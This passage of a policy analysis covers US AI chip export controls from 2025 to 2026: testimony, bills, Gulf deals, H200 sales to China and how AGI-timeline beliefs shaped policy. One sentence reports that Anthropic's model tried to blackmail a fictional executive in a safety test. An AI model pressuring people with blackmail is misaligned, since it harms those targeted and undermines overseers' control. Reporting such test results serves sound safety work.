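Feith also cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The range was wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the middle figure is right, few measures other than perfect enforcement could have reduced China's computing power as much so quickly. That supports Kessler's request for more agents, whatever one thinks about AGI.

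### The chip bills

Members turned these concerns into several bills:

- **The GAIN AI Act** would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate put it into its annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version that December.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require chipmakers to build in ways of detecting diversion. John Moolenaar, the select committee's Republican chairman, said in June 2025 that it would make companies verify where chips were and report diversion to the government.
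- **The Remote Access Security Act** would extend export control law to chips rented over the internet. The House passed it in January 2026.
- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would write limits on the most capable chips into law. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress and certify certain things to it before approving sensitive sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026.

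In June 2026, Feith was still urging senators to pass the last three bills. That April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had also approved a set of bills about how BIS works. One of them, listed by LegiList, would give the government ten years to bring cases over export violations. It passed the committee 44 to 0.

None of these requirements depends on when AGI arrives. The ten-year limit would be most useful in a long competition, because a penalty in 2036 cannot undo China's use of computing power in 2026. The threat of a penalty might still deter a smuggler.

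BIS issued a rule against remote access itself in November 2026. Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" and did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

### The testimony side by side

| Date and committee | Witness | Claim about timing | What the witness wanted | Level |
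|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 8, 2025, Senate Commerce | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will be at least as big as the internet | Investment in American data centers, chips and energy | 1 |
| June 12, 2025, House Foreign Affairs subcommittee | Jeffrey Kessler, BIS | China is "catching up quickly" in chips | More money for enforcement | 0 |
| June 25, 2025, House select committee | Clark, Anthropic | Transformative AI at the end of 2026 or in early 2027 | Stronger chip controls on China; limits on exporting some model weights | 3 |
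| June 25, 2025, House select committee | Beall, AI Policy Network | AGI's date is unknown; superintelligence is possible within several years | Chip tracking; an end to remote access | 1 |
| June 25, 2025, House select committee | Mahnken, defense think tank | AI's course is nearly impossible to predict | Export controls combined with other measures | 0 |
| December 2, 2025, Senate Foreign Relations | Chhabra, Anthropic | Powerful AI before Trump leaves office | Protection of the American lead in AI | 3 |
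| January 14, 2026, House Foreign Affairs | Finer, former Biden official | AI is advancing rapidly; no date | Stronger controls on chips and chipmaking tools | 1 |
| June 11, 2026, Senate Banking | Feith, former Trump official | AI will drive growth and military affairs; no date | The chip bills; better enforcement | 1 |
| July 14, 2026, House Foreign Affairs | Kessler, BIS | None | More money for enforcement | 0 |

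### Who gains if Congress believes AGI is near?

Anthropic made both of the level 3 forecasts in the table, and it has a lot to gain from chip controls. The controls hold back its Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers, since factories can make only so many. Clark told the select committee that AI companies kept buying more computing power than they had ever projected.

Clark also asked for things that would directly increase Anthropic's sales. He wanted agencies to be able to buy from AI companies without intermediaries, and he proposed that the government find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to it. Lawmakers who think a transformative technology is 18 months away are more likely to agree to these requests quickly.

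Representative Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked at the hearing how Anthropic managed potential conflicts of interest. She noted that members of its team had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and in the Biden administration. Clark replied that the company had a simple goal, to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on", and that it worked with people from many backgrounds. He did not describe any safeguard against conflicts.

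The suspicion has some precedent. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 about a race with China to AGI, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, since renamed. Its criticism is more credible because it names the foundation and its grantees among those that spread the story of the race.

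Clark's forecast could still be sincere even though his company had an interest in it. Anthropic was spending heavily on chips, as a company would if it believed his date. Clark also told Congress that Anthropic's best model had tried to blackmail a fictional executive in a test, and he asked the government to test AI models for such risks. Someone who only wanted to sell the model would have left out the blackmail result, though Clark did argue that safer products sell better.

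Companies that sell chips have the opposite interest, because selling to China looks less dangerous if AGI is far off. Nvidia has called the controls misguided. Well-funded companies profit from both short and long forecasts, so members of Congress can't tell which forecast is right by asking who profits.

BIS could also have gained from predicting that transformative AI would arrive soon. Kessler was asking for large budget increases at hearings about an "AI arms race", and a forecast like Clark's would have helped make the request seem urgent. In his July 2026 statement, he relied on caseloads and penalties instead. This is only weak evidence of what he expected from AI, since budget hearings are largely about staffing.

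## Why did the Trump administration drop the framework and promote AI exports?

Trump officials said they were dropping the diffusion framework because it burdened American companies and offended friendly countries. They then set out to sell American chips, models and software to as many of those countries as possible. They mainly argued that lasting influence comes from market share, which takes years to build. This argument is much stronger if AI improves steadily and many companies remain competitive than if one company may soon pull far ahead. David Sacks, the White House adviser who made the argument most prominently, wrote in August 2025 that forecasts of one company suddenly pulling ahead had been wrong.

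### The announcement of May 13, 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rescission two days before companies had to start complying with most of the framework. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials said the framework would have stifled innovation with "burdensome new regulatory requirements" and hurt relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". Microsoft had made the same complaint about a second tier in February.

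Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called the Biden policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told his enforcement staff not to apply it. He promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. BIS also promised a replacement rule but gave no date.

The decision to drop the framework is poor evidence of what officials expected from AI. They objected to the framework's drawbacks, and someone who expected AGI in 2027 could have made the same objections. Nobody quoted in the announcement discussed how fast AI was improving, and officials did not dispute the earlier claims that the United States was in a critical window or that the next generation of models would make weapons easier to build.

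The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued three pieces of guidance the same day, all aimed at keeping chips and computing power from China or discouraging the use of Chinese chips. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies in every country that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips risked violating US export controls. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed the chips with American software, or had them made with American tools, without the necessary licenses. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) described the guidance more bluntly, as stating that any use of the chips anywhere would be a violation. Under either version, a buyer in Malaysia had a legal reason to choose Nvidia over Huawei, so the guidance helped American sales as well as security.

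The second document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), covered data centers that train AI models for Chinese customers. It repeated the older military argument that access to advanced chips for training could help China's military intelligence services and its weapons of mass destruction programs. A supplier might need a license if it knew that a model would serve one of those purposes. Because the supplier had to know this, most remote renting of chips remained unrestricted. In the third document, BIS advised companies on how to spot buyers who might divert chips.

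### The Gulf deals

Trump was visiting Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates that week. During the trip, American and Emirati officials announced plans for a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

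A year later, officials agreed to allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies run there.

Under the framework, Qatar's country cap would have been at most 100,000 H100s. The department did not specify what counts as an advanced chip. If QAI bought Nvidia's B200, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, its share would be worth:

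100,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 228,000 H100s

That is more than twice the cap. But the framework also let a vetted company from a country like Qatar install about 320,000 H100s by 2027, and vetted American companies could have added their own, so Qatar could have received chips on this scale under either policy. The bigger change was in procedure. Biden's officials published limits for most of the world, while Trump's negotiated with one government at a time. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), a critical essay on Trump's AI policy, also compared his export plan to a simplified version of the framework.

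### The argument from market share

Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, made his case at an Amazon conference in Washington on June 10, 2025. MeriTalk reported that Trump had told him in his first week that the United States had to win the AI race. According to Nextgov's *Trump’s AI and Crypto Czar touts AI policy that prioritizes U.S. proliferation* (2025), Sacks said he did not want advanced chips to reach adversaries, "but we also have to care about market share." CIO Dive quotes him as saying that if Huawei was everywhere in five years with 80 percent of the market, "that means we lost."

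The argument depends on the cost of switching suppliers. When a country buys Nvidia's chips, its programmers write software for them, its companies build products on American cloud services and models, and its engineers learn to maintain these systems. If a later government preferred Huawei, it would have to pay to redo much of this work, and the cost would grow with every year of use. If Washington refuses to sell, the country may start with Huawei, and the same costs will then tie it to China.

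Even opponents of the policy accept much of this. An essay in Phenomenal World quotes the technology policy scholar Marietje Schaake on the "powerful lock-in effects" of AI systems that countries build into important services. But the essay also describes governments trying to free themselves from foreign technology in the name of "digital sovereignty". Countries that know the US wants them to depend on its technology have a reason to buy from other suppliers as well.

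Influence of this kind accumulates slowly. If a country buys the same amount of computing power every year for ten years and stays with its first supplier, that supplier gets ten years of sales. But if transformative AI arrives after two years and settles the competition between the United States and China, the remaining eight years of sales no longer affect the outcome. The supplier may even have provided the computing power for such AI to a country that cannot be trusted with it.

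Huawei also needs time to become the threat Sacks described. Feith, the former National Security Council official, later put Huawei's 2026 production at 1 to 2 percent of American computing capacity. To go from 2 percent of American output to 80 percent of a market shared with American companies, Huawei would have to increase its output about 200-fold relative to theirs, or about 2.9-fold every year for five years. Such growth is very unlikely, though Huawei could win over some countries long before it reached 80 percent.

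As long as Nvidia can sell every chip TSMC makes for it, a chip sold to the Gulf is one that another customer does not get. Exports can then change which countries depend on American technology, but can't do much to increase total American sales.

### Sacks on "rapid take-off"

On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks published a post on X about where AI was heading. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted it in full. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote, referring to people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. He said they had predicted a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model would improve itself, "leaving others in the dust, and quickly achieving a godlike superintelligence".

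Sacks argued that no AI model had taken off. The leading models had similar test scores, and companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought would be impossible if one model had taken off. Models were also developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics. He added that people still had to give AI its goals and check its work, and called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, also dismissed the idea that AGI would arrive soon.

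If Sacks was right, no laboratory was about to make everyone else's chips and customers irrelevant, so competing patiently for customers was a sensible strategy. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) highlighted his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

Close competition is good evidence that no take-off had occurred by August 2025, but his conclusion went further than that. People who expect a take-off generally expect it to begin when AI can do most of the work of AI research, and they too would expect rivals to stay close until then. The similar test scores are therefore weak evidence about whether one will occur by 2027 or 2030.

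The same evidence can support stricter controls. If leads disappear within months because competitors copy and overtake one another, a Chinese company with enough chips could be one of those competitors. Sacks wrote about five American companies, which had all the chips they could afford.

Sacks's post is the clearest statement of a view about timelines behind the export policy, but he published it three months after BIS dropped the framework, so it can't show that this view caused the decision. He was already talking about market share in June, before he could cite GPT-5 as evidence.

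### The Action Plan and the export order

On July 23, 2025, the White House released its main AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), signed by Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the acting national security adviser, Marco Rubio. They predicted that AI would bring "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once." This closely matches the definition of transformative AI, but they gave no date. Elsewhere they described AI as at an "early stage" and said slow adoption, especially in large organizations, was holding back its benefits. Both remarks are more consistent with expecting a long contest than a short one.

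The foreign policy chapter of America's AI Action Plan proposed exporting the whole American AI stack to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It called failing to meet foreign demand an "unforced error" that would send buyers to America's rivals. The plan aimed to turn the current American lead in chips, data centers and models into an "enduring" alliance.

The same chapter contains several proposals for tougher controls:

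- using location-checking features on chips to make sure they are not in countries of concern
- working with intelligence agencies to find diverted chips, and doing more checks in high-risk countries where BIS has no officer
- controlling components of chipmaking machines, since existing controls mostly covered complete systems
- pressing allies to match American controls, with tariffs and the foreign direct product rule as threats if they sold China what American companies could not

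America's AI Action Plan called for denying chips to adversaries because computing power brings both economic and military gains, a reason Oren Cass later copied in his testimony. It also said that the most powerful models might pose new risks "in the near future" by helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. BIS had given similar reasons for the diffusion framework. The Biden and Trump administrations largely agreed about what to keep from China but disagreed about what to allow other countries.

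The same day, Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), an order to carry out the export proposal. He wrote that AI would define economic growth, national security and competitiveness "for decades to come". He made it American policy to "preserve and extend" the country's leadership in AI, the same phrase Jake Sullivan had used in January to defend the framework.

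The order tells the Commerce Department to invite proposals from groups of companies, called consortia. Each proposal must cover five layers:

1. chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking
2. systems for preparing and labeling data
3. AI models
4. security measures
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

A consortium must also name the countries it wants to sell to, say who would build and own the data centers, and list the federal help it wants. The commerce secretary selects proposals after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the White House science office. The selected consortia get priority for government loans, loan guarantees, investment and political risk insurance. The order creates no new controls on adversaries, but every proposal must comply with existing export rules, including ECRA.

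### The program by late 2026

The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on November 16, 2026, almost 16 months after Trump signed the order. By then it had renamed the program American SI Exports, using the government's new abbreviation for "super intelligence". Nineteen companies lead the consortia, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, according to *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (Free Press Journal, 2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu" and that chosen packages will get faster export control reviews.

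The department is also setting up an office, which the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes as the main gateway for these exports.

The program may not win much influence if companies would have made the same sales without it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged officials to use the program as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. The software company Salesforce, which leads one of the consortia, illustrates their concern because, as Stan reports, its technology already supported government work in more than 30 countries before the department selected it.

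From November 30, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers. This makes the program more flexible but weakens its original rationale, because a country that buys only American chips can run Chinese models on them. Several of China's best models are free to download. The country would then depend on the United States for hardware but on China for the models its citizens use.

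### How the texts score

| Date | Source | Claim about time | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2025 | BIS announcement and guidance | None | 0 |
| June 10, 2025 | Sacks at the Amazon conference | The United States will have lost if Huawei has 80 percent of the market in five years | 2 |
| July 23, 2025 | Action Plan | AI will bring an industrial revolution, undated; new security risks may come "in the near future" | 1 |
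| July 23, 2025 | Executive order | AI will shape growth and security "for decades to come" | 1 |
| August 9, 2025 | Sacks on X | Forecasts of rapid take-off have failed; AI keeps improving | 1 |
| November 23, 2026 | Qatar announcement | None about AI's abilities | 0 |

Arguments that very powerful AI is not near score low on this scale. Sacks's August post scores 1, and the forecast for the end of 2026 by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark scores 3, but both men relied equally on a view about timelines. Clark used short timelines to argue for restricting chips, and Sacks used longer ones to argue for selling them to most of the world. If either man was wrong about timelines, his policy would lose much of its justification.

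Sacks's June remark scores 2 because he treated five years as long enough to lose the race. But he was talking about market share, and his later post makes it unlikely that he had AGI in mind.

### Smuggling, security and computing power abroad

Critics' most immediate worry was that chips sold to friendly countries would end up in China. Sacks replied at the June conference that people talked as if smugglers could carry the chips in a briefcase, but that they came in server racks that were "eight feet tall" and weighed two tons, so it was easy to check that they were still in place (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*).

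Sacks had a point about the largest data centers. Nvidia's biggest racks hold 72 chips, so 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks, and an inspector could count those. But Nvidia's chips also come in eight-chip servers that weigh under 300 pounds. Six weeks after Sacks spoke, Fortune (2025) summarized a Financial Times investigation that found smugglers had brought more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months. Chinese distributors often sold the chips in ready-made racks.

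Counting racks also doesn't address customers who use the chips over the internet. On the day it named the export consortia, the administration acted on both problems by announcing new limits on foreign data centers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt there if they meet reporting requirements. Biden's framework would have required licenses for large shipments to all five countries, so the extension effectively restored part of it.

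Foreign data centers also create a risk that local staff or a foreign government could steal a model's weights. Commerce officials said in the Qatar announcement that the deal had "rigorous" rules on physical access, remote access and checking customers' identities, and that BIS would monitor compliance. The announcement included no further details of the rules, whereas BIS had published the framework's security conditions, so outside experts could judge whether they were strict enough. Negotiated terms can fit a particular site better, but officials who want a deal may be tempted to relax them.

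The last objection is that computing power will move out of the United States. A chip like the B200 uses roughly 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could eventually run about 2.5 million of them. Under the framework, a vetted American company could put no more than 7 percent of its chips in a country like the Emirates. American companies would have needed about 36 million such chips worldwide to fill the campus within that limit.

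The administration responded by trying to build data centers faster in the United States, and much of the Action Plan is about permits and electricity for them. Officials also reserved two thirds of Qatar's allowance for American operators, who must obey American law wherever they work.

The protection this gives depends on how long the competition lasts. A government that broke its promises could soon be unable to replace its aging chips. That threat is powerful in a contest that lasts decades, but it would matter much less to a government that already had two million chips when someone worked out how to build AGI.

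## Why were advanced chip sales to China reopened, and how did critics reply?

Between July 2025 and January 2026, Trump officials extended their export drive beyond friendly countries by reopening sales of some advanced AI chips to China. They argued that these were not America's best chips, that Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology, and that the government would earn money from the sales. Their main statements contained no forecast about AGI. Outside commentators did debate whether superintelligence was near, and by late 2026 events had contradicted those who thought AI had stalled.

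### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit the October 2023 limits. In April 2025, the government told the company that it now needed a license to sell the chip in China. Nvidia told investors that officials were concerned the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That argument, which BIS had also used in 2022, scores 0 on the explicitness scale.

Officials lifted the chip ban three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Phenomenal World attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", and stressed that the H20 was Nvidia's fourth-best chip. In August, Trump announced that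 Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales.

Lutnick's choice of words backfired because, in China, talk of foreigners selling addiction recalls the nineteenth-century opium trade. Phenomenal World reports that angry officials told developers not to buy the H20, and that China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips a few weeks later.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. He said this would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the Rubin generation that was to follow them.

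The table compares the chips' total processing performance (TPP) and memory, using the manufacturers' specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | US policy on sales to China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
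| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | About 60,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

By this measure, an H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as an H20, and a B300 is nearly four times as powerful as an H200. But TPP understates how well the H20 runs a finished model. Its memory is fast enough to produce about 57 words a second for a single user of a 70-gigabyte model, compared with 48 for an H100.

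### The January 2026 rule

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security carried out the H200 decision by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is just under the TPP limit.

In the preamble, which scores 0, BIS wrote that the change was necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI and mentioned the need to keep America's technological superiority. It did not explain how selling chips to the country's main rival would achieve either. It stated its purpose most clearly when discussing the conditions, which it intended to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That goal is much more modest than the largest possible lead and resembles the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022.

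To get case-by-case review, an exporter must meet several conditions:

- **Supply:** The exports must not delay any American customer's order or use foundry capacity needed for American customers.
- **Volume:** Total shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States.
- **Customers:** The buyer must screen the people who use its chips. The exporter must also list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
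- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory must check samples of the chips in the United States before they leave.

The customer checks are hard to reconcile with BIS's 2022 argument that military-civil fusion justified restricting sales to everyone in China. In 2026, BIS relied on exporters and Chinese buyers to keep the chips away from military users, and it did not explain in the preamble what had changed.

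### The dispute over fees

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) bars the government from charging a fee in connection with an export license application. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. Critics argued that the 15 percent arrangement for the H20 broke both rules.

Two possible defenses of the payments are not very convincing. One is that the government was not charging for the application itself, but if a company can get a license only by promising the government a share of its sales, the payment is closely connected with the application. The other is that the companies agreed to pay, but the constitutional ban has no exception for willing exporters.

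Officials used a different method for the H200. On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS kept a presumption of denial for licenses to ship it to China from outside the United States. Nvidia therefore had to bring the chips into the United States, pay the duty and have them tested before sending them to China. Trump exempted chips that helped build the American technology supply chain, so the duty fell largely on chips that would be re-exported.

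The objection under ECRA is weaker against this arrangement because an import duty is legally neither a license fee nor an export tax. But importers pay the duty on these chips mainly because the chips are bound for China, and some commentators still consider it an illegal charge for a license. Nvidia, which had lobbied for the sales, has the most obvious grounds to sue.

### What has reached China

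Sales began slowly. In July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, as Reuters reported in *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

The American licenses allowed far more. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. If all ten had the full allowance, they could have bought a million H200s. David Feith's estimate of smuggling implies that China had computing power equal to about two million H100s. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so a million H200s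 would have added roughly half as much again.

The Chinese government was the main obstacle to sales. White House adviser David Sacks said as early as January 2026 that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). By November, about 600,000 of the chips were still in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

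Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending October 25. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

These figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the stockpile estimate may be too high. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, so mainland China probably had tens of thousands of licensed H200s by December 2026.

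The sales did little for American taxpayers. A 25 percent duty on $2.4 billion would raise at most $600 million, about what the federal government spends in 45 minutes.

The administration was also divided. Caputo and Curi's *Scoop* (2026) reported on November 11 that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times and that Lutnick had stalled them. Nine days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

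Beijing's refusal is a serious problem for the argument that selling chips to China would make it dependent on them. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government saw the danger of relying on them and could block the purchases.

### Objections that do not rely on AGI

Many opponents objected on military or commercial grounds. Phenomenal World reports that, after the H20 reversal, security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration warned Lutnick in a letter that the sales endangered America's "economic and military edge" in AI. Representative Brian Mast objected to the H200 decision on similar grounds. On the day Trump announced that decision, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that smuggled H100s and H200s to China, and a federal prosecutor called the chips integral to modern military applications.

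Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away, or impossible, can accept this military case because it rests on uses of today's AI. The Chinese military has already sought American-designed chips for those uses. The case is weaker for weapons design, because weapons laboratories need few chips.

Sullivan made a more commercial argument in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. He said China's main constraint in AI was chips, rather than power, money or talent. With H200s, he argued, companies such as Tencent and Alibaba could build data centers abroad and offer Chinese models worldwide, defeating Sacks's aim of having the world run on American technology. Sullivan also doubted that Nvidia needed the Chinese market, since the company's market value had grown from under $400 billion to several trillion while the controls were in place.

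He admitted that his Situation Room exercises on the AI race had never included the United States rolling back its own controls, and said, "Maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part."

Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, raised the supply problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. American AI companies all said they were short of computing power, and AI chips were using so much memory that phones and televisions were getting more expensive. BIS tried to prevent sales to China from making the shortage worse, but it is hard to verify that a factory would not have used the same capacity for an American customer.

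### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

In January 2026, Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, published an article in Foreign Affairs about how to choose a policy without knowing where AI is heading. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they ask three questions:

1. Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, or level off for an extended period?
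2. Will rivals find it easy or hard to copy breakthroughs?
3. Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or concentrating on using and imitating what exists?

They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself. The alternative is "bounded and jagged" AI, which is very good at some tasks but poor at others and eventually reaches limits, at least for a while. Three questions with two possible answers each give eight possible worlds. The last column of the table gives their advice on chip controls or, where they offer none, their broader strategy.

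| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" at every stage of chip production; consider a crash program like the Manhattan Project |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Protect chips, model weights and talent; share AI selectively with allies; use the lead to make AI safer |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Prepare defenses against AI-enabled attacks; use chip controls to buy time, unless China has good chips of its own |
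| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to strengthen defenses; spread American systems and invest in robotics |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Keep controls to slow China, but do not let them hinder sales of American AI elsewhere |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead for medicine, education and industry; keep critical technology at home |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American AI as fast as possible; controls bring less benefit and may even do harm |
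| 8 | No | Easy | No | Compete for customers, as in earlier contests over 5G phone networks |

In this scheme, the value of controls depends both on whether superintelligence is coming and on how hard it is to catch up. Controls are still valuable in World 5, where superintelligence is not coming. They are nearly useless in World 3 if China can make good chips, even though superintelligence is coming. An official therefore can't choose a chip policy from a forecast of AI progress alone.

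Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they consider most likely, check how their policy would perform in the most dangerous ones, and know which policies they could reverse. Chip sales are hard to reverse, because Washington can refuse a sale now and approve it next year, but it can't recall chips that have already been sold. Some of the harms of refusing are also hard to reverse, since Chinese developers who learn to use Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia.

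Suppose an official thinks that selling H200s would do 10 units of harm if superintelligence arrives soon and 1 unit of good if it doesn't. If the chance of superintelligence arriving soon is 20 percent, the expected loss is 1.2 units (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). The sales make sense only if the chance is below about 9 percent. These numbers are invented, but with estimates like these, someone can oppose the sales while thinking superintelligence is probably not close. The same reasoning may explain how Sullivan could call the H200 decision "nuts" in December and publish a framework about uncertainty in January.

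### Brookings' reply

Brookings' commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 26, 2026) addressed the first of Sullivan and Feldman's questions. It argued that blocking chip sales might have made sense if superintelligence was a few years away and required chips that only America had, because a short delay could have given the United States a permanent advantage. Otherwise, strict controls would mainly cut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors.

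This conditional argument is reasonable but incomplete. The extreme version of the controls does need an extreme reason, but strict controls can have other reasons, including the military ones, so they might be justified even without superintelligence. Brookings partly addressed this by arguing that catching up was easy, citing the Chinese company Zhipu, which had built GLM-5, a model with coding abilities similar to those of American systems, entirely on Chinese chips.

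The conclusion also depended on the premise that superintelligence was not close. Brookings wrote that scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with only modest improvements on some tests, and that the leading models were becoming hard to tell apart. It expected future progress to come from useful applications.

That premise no longer held by the end of the year. In March 2026, the best models scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a new reasoning test from the organization ARC Prize in which people could solve every environment. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70 percent on the standard version and 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a major conjecture in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research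 and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, the month Brookings published its commentary.

The last figure is the most relevant to superintelligence, which Sullivan and Feldman define partly by AI's ability to improve itself. Anthropic produced this estimate using ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work. These results show that AI progress had not plateaued, but they do not establish that superintelligence is imminent.

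### Why fast progress does not prove that controls work

The effect of chip controls is the difference between what China can do under them and what it could have done without them. Rapid progress at American companies does not measure that difference, because AI could be heading quickly toward superintelligence while Chinese companies copy each advance within months, as in World 3.

Sebastian Mallaby, who supported the controls in 2022, put this problem to McGuire on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast. He thought Chinese models were only three to six months behind. Smugglers were bringing in chips, and Chinese companies could still legally train their models on American cloud services. He argued that with such a small lead, it may matter more who puts AI to use faster.

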